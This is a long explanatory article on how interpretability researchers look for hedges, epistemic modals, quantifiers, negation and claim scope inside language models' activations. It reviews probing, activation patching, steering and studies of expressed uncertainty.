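# How Language Models Internally Represent Hedges, Modality and Claim Scope

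## Hedges, modality and scope, and how researchers look for them inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learned to do this from an enormous body of human writing, in which people are often careful about how strongly they assert things. Doctors write "no sign of fracture", forecasters write "probably", and scientists write "in some patients". These words set how strong a claim is and how broadly it applies. Removing them usually leaves a grammatical sentence that sounds more confident.

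Interpretability researchers study what a model computes between its input and its output. They look for hedges, modal words, quantifiers and negation in the intermediate numbers, called activations. They want to know whether the activations encode the difference between "the drug works" and "the drug might work", whether the rest of the computation depends on that difference, and where it disappears. This matters because a model misleads readers when its summary of a study is less cautious than the study itself.

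### Words that weaken, limit or deny

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, as in "I think he was born in 1961". Epistemic modals overlap with hedges, but they specifically mark a claim as possible, probable or certain given some body of knowledge, as in "it might rain tomorrow" or "she must have gone home". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* compares them to a detective's list of suspects, where anyone the evidence has not ruled out might be guilty, and the last one left must be. Because the list depends on the evidence, the same "might" claim can be true for one speaker and false for a better-informed one. Modals also differ in how strongly they commit the speaker to a claim. *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!* (von Fintel and Gillies, 2010) ranks "must" above "almost certainly", followed by "presumably" and then "might".

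A quantifier specifies how much of a group a claim covers, as "some" does in "some patients improved". A generic statement, such as "ravens are black", makes a general claim without a quantifier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that people accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although every egg-laying duck is female. They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true of about one tick in a hundred, but reject "humans are right-handed", which is true of more than nine humans in ten. Generics don't correspond to any fixed proportion, so the reader has to supply one.

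Negation reverses a sentence's polarity, which is whether the sentence affirms or denies its content, as in "the drug did not reduce pain". Like modals and quantifiers, a negation applies to a particular part of the sentence, called its semantic scope. In the radiology note "right upper lobe volume loss and probably pneumonia", "probably" applies only to the pneumonia, and the volume loss is stated as fact. The note comes from *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), which marks every hedge and negation, along with its scope, in more than 20,000 biomedical sentences. Even trained linguists found some scopes undecidable. For example, "no primary impairment" of a patient's metabolism can mean that there is no impairment, or that there is one but it is not primary.

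Examples in the same collection show that hedge words alone are not enough to identify hedges. "Appear" is often a hedge, but when larvae "appear" two days after their siblings, it means they turn up, so a detector that fires on every "appear" is not detecting hedging. "Cannot be completely excluded" contains a negative word but expresses possibility. Vincze and colleagues concluded that whether a phrase is a hedge depends on the keyword, its context and the syntax together.

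Claim scope is the range of people, cases, times and conditions that a claim covers, as in "adults over 65, for up to twelve weeks". It is different from semantic scope, and a sentence with no modal, quantifier or negation still has a claim scope, often a very wide one. In medicine, getting the claim scope wrong is called hasty generalization. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* counts a conclusion about a broad population as hasty when the sample is too small or too uniform, or when the researchers give no reason to think that the sample resembles the population.

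### From a cautious finding to a flat summary

Suppose a study finds that a drug "may have reduced pain in some of the 40 patients", and a model summarises it as "the drug reduces pain". The summary differs from the finding in four ways.

| Change | Sentence after the change | What a reader now takes as settled |
|---|---|---|
| Modal dropped | The drug reduced pain in some of the 40 patients. | The drug did bring relief. |
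| Quantifier dropped | The drug reduced pain in the 40 patients. | The relief extended to the group, not just to part of it. |
| Sample dropped | The drug reduced pain. | Nothing limits the finding to these 40 people. |
| Past tense turned into present | The drug reduces pain. | Pain relief is a standing property of the drug. |

Dropping the modal makes the claim stronger. The other changes make it broader, and the sentence at the bottom is a generic. Overclaiming means stating a claim more strongly or more broadly than the evidence or the source supports. The summary overclaims without inventing any facts, so a checker that compares only drugs, symptoms and outcomes would find no errors.

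There is evidence that readers notice the change of tense, even though it looks like the most minor of the four. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people research conclusions in three versions: a present-tense generic, a past-tense statement, and a hedged statement with "might" or "the study suggests". They also collected ratings from two chatbots. On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points below the generics and the hedged versions 0.30 below, so the past tense narrowed the perceived claim about as much as an explicit hedge did. But past-tense statements were rated slightly more credible than generics, and hedged statements less credible. This difference is a reason to look for tense and modality separately inside a model.

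### Doubt in the source, in the model and in the wording

"Uncertainty" in a language model can refer to three things: the qualifiers in the text the model reads, the model's own uncertainty about an answer, and the uncertainty its wording expresses to a listener. It is easy to mistake an experiment on one for evidence about another.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured a model's intrinsic confidence in an answer and the confidence its wording conveys. For intrinsic confidence, they asked the model the same question 20 more times and took one minus the share of new answers that contradicted the original. For wording, they used decisiveness, the probability that a listener would give to the claim judging by the response alone. A response such as "Barack Obama is an American politician. I think he was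 born in 1961" contains one decisive assertion and one hedged one. Their faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across a response's assertions. If a model answers "1961" without hedging, with a decisiveness of 1, and 8 of its 20 further answers contradict it, its confidence and faithfulness are both 0.6. A model that hedged an answer it gave every time would also get a lower score.

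Later work uses the related terms semantic uncertainty, which is how far a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and verbal uncertainty, which is how much doubt the wording conveys. Semantic uncertainty is usually measured as semantic entropy.

None of this measures whether a model has represented someone else's hedge. In the drug example, the model can be confident that the study contains the word "may", and a good summary would keep the word for that reason. The model can also hedge its summary because it is uncertain whether the drug works, regardless of the study's wording. The two summaries might be identical, so only the activations or carefully chosen inputs could distinguish these cases.

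### What there is to look at inside a transformer

Most large language models are "decoder-only" transformers, which process text from left to right. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes their parts in a common notation. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At each token's position, this vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. A model stacks many layers, each with two blocks.

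The attention block moves information between positions, using many attention heads in parallel. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier tokens for relevance, takes a weighted mix of their residual streams, transforms the mix and adds it to the current position. One pair of weight matrices determines the relevance scores, and another determines what information is moved. The other block is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which many papers call a feed-forward network. It works on each position separately, expanding the vector into a much wider set of units called neurons, applying a non-linear function and projecting the result back. If *x* is the vector that enters a layer, *a* the attention output and *m* the MLP output, the layer passes on *x* + *a* + *m*, ignoring some rescaling. The MLP computes *m* from *x* + *a*. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns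 the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Because each block only adds to the stream, researchers can treat any activation as a sum of contributions and ask which head or MLP supplied which part. The left-to-right order matters just as much for hedges. In "the drug may have reduced pain", information about "may" can reach "reduced" and "pain", but not "the drug". Many hedges come after the words they qualify. One radiology note in the BioScope collection reads "Atelectasis in the right mid zone is, however, possible". In a left-to-right model, the activations at "Atelectasis" can't contain information about "possible", so anything the model computes about the hedge has to be at a later token. This is one reason experimenters so often read activations at the last token of the prompt, which has access to everything before it.

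### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for "may", a researcher runs many sentences with and without the modal through the frozen model, saves the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token, and fits weights that separate the two groups. Repeating this at every layer shows where the property is easiest to read. A high score means only that the information is present in a simple form. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) give the example "the cats run across the yard". A probe may read "plural" from the activations, but this does not establish that plurality makes the model choose "run" over "runs". Zhang and colleagues add that a probe can learn the task by itself if its input is rich enough, so they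 recommend control tasks.

The difference-in-means method finds a direction in activation space without a classifier. The researcher averages the activations over sentences with the property, averages them over sentences without it, and subtracts the second average from the first. The resulting direction reflects everything that differs between the two sets of sentences, so if the hedged sentences are also longer, it will partly represent length.

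Researchers can also use a direction to steer the model, by adding a multiple of it to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs, and observing how the output changes. If adding the "may" direction turns "the drug reduces pain" into "the drug may reduce pain", the direction affects the output, but it may also change other things. Khorasani and colleagues therefore score interventions on completeness, meaning that the target property changes as intended, and on selectivity, meaning that unrelated properties stay the same. An intervention that adds "may" to a summary but also removes the drug's name would be complete but not selective. They also note that a probe's dividing line need not match how the model uses a property, so they derive their interventions from the model's output scores instead.

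Activation patching replaces part of a model's activations with those from another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "the drug may have reduced pain" and saves its activations, then runs it on "the drug reduced pain" while replacing the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output shifts towards "may", the activation there carries information that affects the output. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where such information is located. The best-known result of this kind concerns facts. Zhang and colleagues describe how an earlier team added noise to the words "Space Needle" until a model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored clean activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The early MLPs at the subject's tokens mattered first, and attention at the final token mattered later. Researchers can also patch the connections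 between components to look for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to produce the behaviour.

Patching gives stronger evidence than probing, but *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that patching results depend on the input pair, the size of the swapped piece, and how researchers score the output. Choosing a pair is especially awkward for hedges because deleting "may have" shortens the sentence and moves every later word to a new position.

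Single neurons are rarely a good unit for studying hedges, modality or scope, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to separate them. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active "features" from a dictionary typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the original vector, and its training penalises both reconstruction error and the total amount of activity. Researchers then label each feature based on the texts where it is active, for example "speculation in medical reports". A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a module's output from that module's input, according to *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026). It can therefore stand in for an MLP layer and let researchers trace how features in one layer feed features in the next. Neither tool reproduces the original perfectly.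 Zhang and colleagues also describe "feature absorption", in which broad, frequent features displace rare, specific ones. This is a concern for modal words, since one general feature for doubt could hide the difference between "might" and "probably".

The logit lens shows what a model would output if it stopped at a middle layer, by applying the final unembedding matrix to the residual stream there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the underlying idea that a transformer refines its prediction step by step rather than producing it all at once at the end. After the prompt "In summary, the drug", a researcher could look for the layer at which "reduces" becomes more likely than "may". The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the output, which is often only roughly true, so information may be present in a form that the logit lens doesn't show. The tuned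 lens, a variant that *MicroLens* (2026) describes, learns a correction for each layer.

Distributed alignment search is the most elaborate of these methods. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it as a way to test a hypothesis about how a network computes. The researcher first writes down a small causal model, for instance "a variable M records whether the claim carries a possibility modal, and M decides whether the summary contains 'may'", and then chooses two inputs, a base without the modal and a source with it. The procedure rotates the activations from both inputs into new coordinates, copies a few coordinates from the source into the base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation, until the network's output matches what the causal model predicts after the swap.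 The method uses a rotation because, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, swapping individual neurons assumes that a variable is stored in a particular set of neurons, while networks often spread it across overlapping directions.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines as the share of swaps after which the output matches the causal model's prediction. Because the search favors any rotation that makes the swap work on the training pairs, a good score is most informative when it is measured on pairs, and preferably sentence types, that were not used in the search.

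### When a property counts as robustly encoded

A probe can easily detect "may" in a model's activations at that word's position, because the word is in the input and has its own embedding. "Robustly encoded" has to mean more than this, and it is reasonable to require three tests. The decoding test is whether a simple decoder can recover the property from the activations much more accurately than suitable controls do. The transfer test is whether the same decoder, without retraining, still works on new wording and new constructions. A decoder trained on "may" should respond to "possibly" and "cannot be excluded", but not to an unhedged statement such as "larvae appear on schedule". The intervention test is whether changing the representation changes behaviour as predicted. Removing the modality should make the summary state the claim without a hedge, and restoring it should bring back the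 "may", with the rest of the summary intact.

Philosophers have proposed similar criteria. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses three for whether an internal state represents something: the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. Decoding corresponds fairly closely to the first criterion and intervention to the second. The third is disputed, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it adds nothing to a list of criteria for identifying representations. Misrepresentation is still useful to look for when studying hedges. If a model's internal state marks a hedged claim as certain, and the model then writes an overconfident summary, the internal error would explain the overconfidence. The transfer test has no exact counterpart among these criteria and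 is included because hedges can be worded in so many ways.

Even the decoding test can be demanding. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied causal questions rather than hedges, but their definition of "encode" would carry over to hedges with little change. They used yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer, but trained a linear probe only on questions that agree with common sense. They say a model encodes the answer to a question when three conditions hold. First, the probe recovers the answer that the stated evidence supports. Second, the same probe gives the opposite answer on a counterfactual partner, a nearly identical prompt with the answer reversed, which rules out a probe that merely responds to the topic. Third, two control directions, one built by the same procedure from nonsense questions and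 one random, stay at chance, which rules out the possibility that almost any direction in such a large vector would work.

On 80 questions, across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Applying the logit lens to the same activations gave 50% to 58%, so the information was present but not yet in a form that the output stage turns into an answer. Accuracy also depended heavily on the question's format. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% when it had to say yes or no and 99% when it chose between two arrows. A model can therefore represent a distinction without expressing it in its answer, so an overconfident summary does not prove that the model failed to represent the hedge.

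The interventions on Qwen2.5-7B had mixed results. Ding and Zhang erased the probe's direction from the model's activations and measured how far its predictions for the two partner prompts still differed. The difference fell by 96%, compared with 32% for the nonsense direction and almost nothing for a random one. But pushing the activations along the direction changed the final answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying in the whole activation vector from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of the 42 answers the model had got wrong. That vector came from layer 27 of 28, where the computation is almost complete, so the copy transferred far more than the one direction.

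The probe did worse still when Ding and Zhang trained it on one sentence template and tested it on another, with average accuracy falling to 67%. On a different benchmark, it was 84% to 91% accurate at layer 24 but close to chance at layer 16. The original labels also partly coincided with the format of the question. Ding and Zhang therefore limit their claim to the wording and syntax they tested. By the stricter standard of robust encoding, their direction passes the decoding test but only part of the other two.

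## How models represent possibility and modal words

The word "possible" can describe an event or qualify a claim. Nobody can chill a drink with fire, however confidently someone says it happened. Chilling a drink with ice is easy, but "she might have chilled the drink with ice" leaves open whether she did, because the speaker doesn't know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind of possibility nomic, meaning limited by the laws of nature, and the second epistemic, meaning limited by knowledge or evidence. If a summary drops "may" from "the drug may reduce pain", it removes the hedge, but pain relief is still just as plausible an event. A model could therefore represent the plausibility of events very well and still drop the hedge.

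Most of the evidence from models' internal representations is about events and comes from sentences without modal words. There is less evidence about the words "may", "might" and "must" themselves.

### Impossible events and improbable sentences

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 short phrases and gave each one four endings. "Baking a cake inside" could continue with "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible, because it violates physics) or "a sigh" (inconceivable, because the phrase needs a physical object). They asked 149 people to sort the completed phrases into these categories, with the inconceivable category labelled "nonsense". The answers matched the researchers' labels for 96% of the probable events and 83% of the inconceivable ones, but for only 63% of the impossible and 55% of the improbable ones. Most disagreements were between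 neighbouring categories. For example, people called impossible events nonsense in 24% of their answers about them.

A second group of 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. People can evidently tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but they don't seem to do it by judging one kind less likely than the other.

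Hu and colleagues measured the surprisal of phrase endings, S(c|p) = −log P(c|p), where P(c|p) is the probability that a model assigns to an ending *c* after a phrase *p*, and averaged it over the tokens of the ending. In five models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Word frequency does not explain this, because the inconceivable endings were more common in ordinary text than the others. A non-neural model that only counted word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate any of the four categories.

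Surprisal also predicted the human likelihood ratings, although it varied widely among impossible and inconceivable events, which people almost always rated close to zero. But it measures possibility only roughly, because a sentence can be improbable for other reasons. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense but stays on topic. Replacing "microscope" with "traveler" makes the sentence merely odd, but "traveler" is less expected after "scientific research", and sentence probabilities are systematically wrong on pairs like this.

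### Directions that separate kinds of event

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, therefore looked for the four categories in the activations. They used matched pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero*, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven." and the same sentence with "a freezer" in place of "an oven". They ran each sentence through the model and saved the activation at the final full stop. For each pair, they subtracted one saved vector from the other (*r₊* − *r₋*), then averaged these differences over many pairs to get a modal difference vector. They computed one such vector for each of the six pairings of the four categories, choosing the layer by cross-validation.

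They classified each new pair of sentences by taking the dot product of each sentence's activation with the modal difference vector. They assigned the sentence with the larger dot product to the first category. This is the difference-in-means method applied to matched pairs.

The main test was whether the vectors worked, without retraining, on three sets of sentences from other researchers. The original impossible sentences broke physical laws, but one of these sets included biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. The original inconceivable sentences put an abstract noun where a physical object belonged, but the other two sets had inanimate things doing what only a person can do, as in "The laptop bought the teacher".

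In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, modal difference vectors classified pairs at least as accurately as sentence probability on every pairing in these collections, and sometimes far more accurately. They also did better than random directions and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most on ordinary text. The advantage was clearest across two sets of deliberately difficult pairs, because only modal difference vectors worked well on both. Sentence probability also worked well when the two sentences contained the same words in a different order, but it failed when the nonsensical sentence was the one that stayed on topic. Principal components worked well on that second set. In models below 2 billion parameters, the results were mixed, and sentence probability was better at telling probable from inconceivable sentences.

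None of the three collections contained both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the vector separating the two was never tested at classifying new material. This matters because inconceivable endings such as "a sigh", "yesterday" and "applause" are abstract, while most of the impossible ones name physical things. Lepori and colleagues also compared the vectors with human ratings of 2,000 unrelated sentences. The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated selectively with how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it brings physical objects and places to mind. They suggest that people may use imagination to tell the two categories apart. A simpler explanation is that the vector partly separates concrete nouns from abstract ones.

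The distinctions appeared in the same order as models grew larger, as training went on, and from early layers to later ones. Models first separated the inconceivable from everything else, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. *Shades of Zero* found a similar pattern in surprisal, with the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo also separating improbable from impossible late in training. Young children also struggle with that distinction and often judge unusual events to be impossible. But noisy labels could explain part of the order, since people agreed least with the researchers' labels on the improbable and impossible items.

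The vectors also fit human judgements that fall between categories. Lepori and colleagues used three of them as coordinates for each sentence and fitted a logistic regression to predict what share of people would give each answer. They tested each fit on a sentence left out of it. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, on a task in which people called events possible or impossible.

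| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

Sentence probability is at a disadvantage because it provides only one coordinate. But random directions and principal components provided three, and their predictions were also worse than those from the modal difference vectors.

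In a preliminary steering experiment, Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what models write. They added a multiple of a vector to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. For "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma produced a tape measure or a ruler without steering. Steering towards "impossible" produced a telescope and a microscope, and steering towards "inconceivable" produced "team" and "word". Other completions barely changed. For example, Llama still gave a bat as the object used to hit a ball when steered towards "inconceivable".

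The team measured each completion's surprisal, which is how unlikely the text was under the unsteered model. Surprisal rose in the expected order, from no steering to steering toward "improbable", "impossible" and "inconceivable". But any large disturbance can raise surprisal, and the only baseline was no steering. Adding random vectors of the same size would have shown how much of the rise was specific to possibility.

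All of these sentences state events without hedging, so the experiments do not show how "might" would affect the vectors in a sentence like "Someone might have baked a cake inside a freezer". If a vector tracks only the event, "might" should have little effect on it.

### What activations show about "may", "might" and "must"

Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, studied modal words directly. They proposed a measure called Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty, or MSU, which is the average distance between a model's activations for a certain and an uncertain version of the same prompt. At layer ℓ, with *N* pairs, it is

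MSU(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(certain) − hᵢ(uncertain)‖,

where *hᵢ* is the residual-stream vector at the last token of prompt *i* and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. They applied it to 3,114 pairs in three small models, two with about half a billion parameters and one with about a billion.

MSU rose with depth in all three models. In the largest, Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 2.67 in the first layer to 31.96 in the last. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that models encode linguistic uncertainty progressively, as a high-level semantic feature.

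The design of the prompts does not support that conclusion. Despite the paper's title, the sentences came from opinion claims that Anthropic had collected for research on persuasion. A typical prompt contains the claim that governments and technology companies "[MASK] do more" to protect privacy online, followed by two possible replacements, "A) Must" and "B) Might". One version of the prompt ends in "A" and the other in "B". Both versions contain both modal words and differ only in the answer letter, so a model's activations after that letter would differ even if the options were "Red" and "Blue".

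Swapping the letters in half of the pairs would not solve this, because MSU takes the distance within each pair before averaging, and the effect of the letter therefore doesn't cancel out. The rise with depth is also hard to interpret, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors usually get longer and the distance between any two of them tends to grow. Sridhar and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found separate clusters for certain and uncertain prompts, but the answer letter could produce those clusters too. A useful control would be to apply the same measure to pairs whose options differ in a way unrelated to certainty, and to divide each distance by the length of the vectors.

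Replacing "must" with "might" in "companies must do more" changes both the type and the strength of the modality, because it turns an obligation into a statement about what could happen. MSU shows that activations respond to a changed token. They may also respond to modality, but this experiment cannot separate the two effects. In a later research proposal, *Controllable Epistemic Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Srivarshinee S (2026) plans activation patching and steering tests with modal words, which would be more informative.

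*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) avoided the changed-word problem by keeping the modal the same and varying its meaning. "Alex must be at school" can state a rule or a parent's conclusion on finding Alex's bedroom empty. Linguists call the first sense "root" and the second "epistemic". The distinction matters for detecting hedges, because "you may leave" gives permission, while "he may have left" expresses doubt.

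For each sense of each modal word, they averaged the model's vectors at the word's position to get a prototype. They then assigned each new sentence to the prototype its own vector resembled more. When an earlier sentence made the intended sense clear, this method was right for 95% of the sentences with "may" and 93% of those with "must" in Pythia, which was the largest of their seven models at 6.9 billion parameters.

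Without that context, the result depended heavily on which sense was more common. The Pythia vectors had the following accuracies on isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles.

| Word and sense | Share of the word's uses in mostly written American English | Accuracy without context |
|---|---|---|
| "May", epistemic | 83% | 99% |
| "May", root | 17% | 27% |
| "Must", root | 84% | 98% |
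| "Must", epistemic | 16% | 19% |

The test sentences contained more epistemic than root uses of "must", so the mix of senses in those sentences does not explain why the vectors leaned towards the root sense.

Word order probably explains part of the failure. Helpful clues often come just after the modal, such as "have" in "may have" or "be" in "must be". A left-to-right model like Pythia has not reached them when it processes the modal. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that reads in both directions, correctly identified 87% of the epistemic uses of "must" in the same sentences. Pythia may therefore represent the modal's sense a few tokens later, at positions that Başar and colleagues did not examine.

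The high scores with context might reflect the topic of the passage, even if the model has not settled on a sense for "must". The earlier sentence favours either a rule or an inference, and a left-to-right model can carry that general topic forward to the position of "must", where it could make the vectors differ. Four smaller models, with fewer than 15 million parameters and trained on far less text, scored only 38% to 74% on the same sentences.

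### How models use modal words in their answers

Tests of a model's answers can show whether it uses modal words correctly, but not how. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to choose the right modal word for short stories. For example, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. The toy "must" or "has to" be in the third box if the story rules out the other two, but it "may" or "might" be in either remaining box if the story rules out only one.

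A model that always answers "must" gets half of these questions right, so Li and colleagues also counted how often a model was right on both versions of a story. Qwen2-7B got 51.2% of single questions right but only 2.4% of pairs. The larger Qwen2.5-72B got 95.3% and 90.7%. All four model families did better when the right word expressed necessity than when it expressed possibility. In a second experiment, models had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt" in stories where one character moves an object without another noticing. The best model scored 72.8%, and models did much better on statements about facts than on statements about characters' beliefs.

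Li and colleagues infer that models don't fully know what these expressions mean. But their experiments measure only the models' answers, and Ding and Zhang showed with causal questions that a model can encode the right answer and still give the wrong one.

According to Li and colleagues, Sileo and Moens found that earlier language models performed poorly on words that express probability, and that training on human judgements helped. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding expressions of uncertainty to a prompt could raise or lower a model's accuracy.

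Newer models draw many of the right conclusions from modal words, at least when the question is simple. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party is certain to be there. Answering "yes" would clearly be overclaiming. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" or on questions whose answer is "no", whichever was lower. Only nine models scored above 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

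Negated questions accounted for many of the strongest models' errors. On questions without negation, Gemma 4 31B was right 98% of the time both when the conclusion followed and when it did not, but its overall score was only 0.675. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 89% and 87% of the time in those two cases, and its overall score was 0.570. Many smaller models had a more basic problem. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, answered "yes" to almost every question, whether or not the inference was valid. Even without the negated questions, only 10 of the 29 models beat chance.

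A hedge can also change how much a model relies on a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements in 19 styles and checked whether the models' answers followed the statement or their own knowledge. Across the 16 models analyzed, weak statements such as "The capital of France might be London" were significantly less persuasive than the average style. Instructions such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were significantly more persuasive than average, but statements with "definitely" were not.

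Models' responses to such phrases depend on more than how confident the phrases sound. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested whether ten models would confirm a belief that a speaker had expressed, using 18 different expressions. The models were generally more accurate when the belief was true. The gap was nearly the same for "vaguely remember" (50 percentage points) and "am certain" (49), although they express very different levels of confidence. For "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher when the belief was false.

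### Which tests of robust encoding these results pass

The behavioural studies and the surprisal results cannot pass the decoding, transfer or intervention test, because they do not examine activations.

Lepori's modal difference vectors pass the decoding test in models with at least 2 billion parameters. They also pass the transfer test for most pairings of categories, except impossible versus inconceivable, which had no outside test. The steering results are encouraging, but without a random-vector control they don't establish that the vectors pass the intervention test. These results all concern the plausibility of events.

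Başar and colleagues have the best result for modal words. Their prototypes pass the decoding test when the context makes the word's sense clear, though the vectors may reflect the topic of that context. They built separate prototypes for each word and each collection of sentences, so they did not test transfer from "may" to "must" or between collections. They also did not intervene on the vectors. *Mapping Clinical Doubt* does not pass the decoding test, because its measure cannot distinguish a change in modality from a change of answer letter, and it includes no transfer or intervention tests.

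## What happens inside a model when it hedges

The experiments so far dealt with modal words and events in text that a model reads, but models also write hedges. Asked "What is the 29th largest city in England?", a model might answer "It's Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", and something in its activations must make one opening more likely than the other. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced the difference to a single direction in the residual stream. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) traced it to about twenty sparse features in a smaller model. Both teams made a model express more doubt by changing these activations.

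### A direction for expressed doubt

Ji and colleagues measure verbal uncertainty as one minus the decisiveness that Yona and colleagues used. If *C* is the question, *U* is the model's answer and *P* is the claim that the answer makes, then

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C),

where Pr(P | U, C) is the listener's probability for the claim.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rated the verbal uncertainty of several sampled answers to each question, and the team averaged the scores. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the average ratings of four of the researchers. Its instructions included examples that gave 0.2 to an answer with "I think", 0.4 to one with both "I'm not really sure" and "may be", and 1 to "I don't know". The scale therefore treats a refusal to answer as an extreme hedge, which matters for nearly every result below.

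To measure semantic uncertainty, the team sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the semantic entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B when McDonald's sold its millionth burger. Four of the ten samples declined to give a date, three gave a date in the mid-1950s, and the other three each had a different meaning, so the entropy was 1.42. It can range from 0, when all ten answers match in meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ.

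Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, so it can be low when the model is wrong. Llama kept answering 6 when asked for a third divided by a half, which is two-thirds, and the entropy was zero. The entropy was also zero for a question about which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, because the model answered all ten times that it had no information.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three sets of short factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA). Verbal and semantic uncertainty were only moderately correlated. For Llama, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure is low partly because Llama refused in every sample for 31% of those questions, which gives high verbal uncertainty but an entropy of zero. But Mistral refused only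 6% of NQ-Open questions, and its correlation on that set was still only 0.24. These models often state an answer without hedging even though their other samples disagree with it.

To find the direction, Ji and colleagues asked the models to hedge whenever they were uncertain, and then picked out the questions with the highest and lowest verbal uncertainty. At each layer *l*, they computed

r̂⁽ˡ⁾ = mean of h⁽ˡ⁾(x) over uncertain questions − mean of h⁽ˡ⁾(x) over certain questions,

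where h⁽ˡ⁾(x) is the residual-stream vector at the last token of question *x*. Dividing r̂⁽ˡ⁾ by its length gives the verbal uncertainty feature, r⁽ˡ⁾. The model has not yet written any of its answer at that token, so the direction reflects the doubt that it is about to express.

From the middle layers onwards, the two groups of questions formed separate clusters, and the directions from the three question sets were very similar. The team then steered the models by changing the activations at every token:

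h⁽ˡ⁾(x) ← h⁽ˡ⁾(x) + α r⁽ˡ⁾.

In all three models, a positive α made the answers express more doubt and a negative α made them express less. The direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two question sets. Because a language model had both selected the questions and scored the results, the team built a second version of the direction without using that model. They instead used a separate text-embedding model to select questions whose answers resembled phrases such as "Your guess is as good as mine". Steering Llama with this version changed its verbal uncertainty in the same way.

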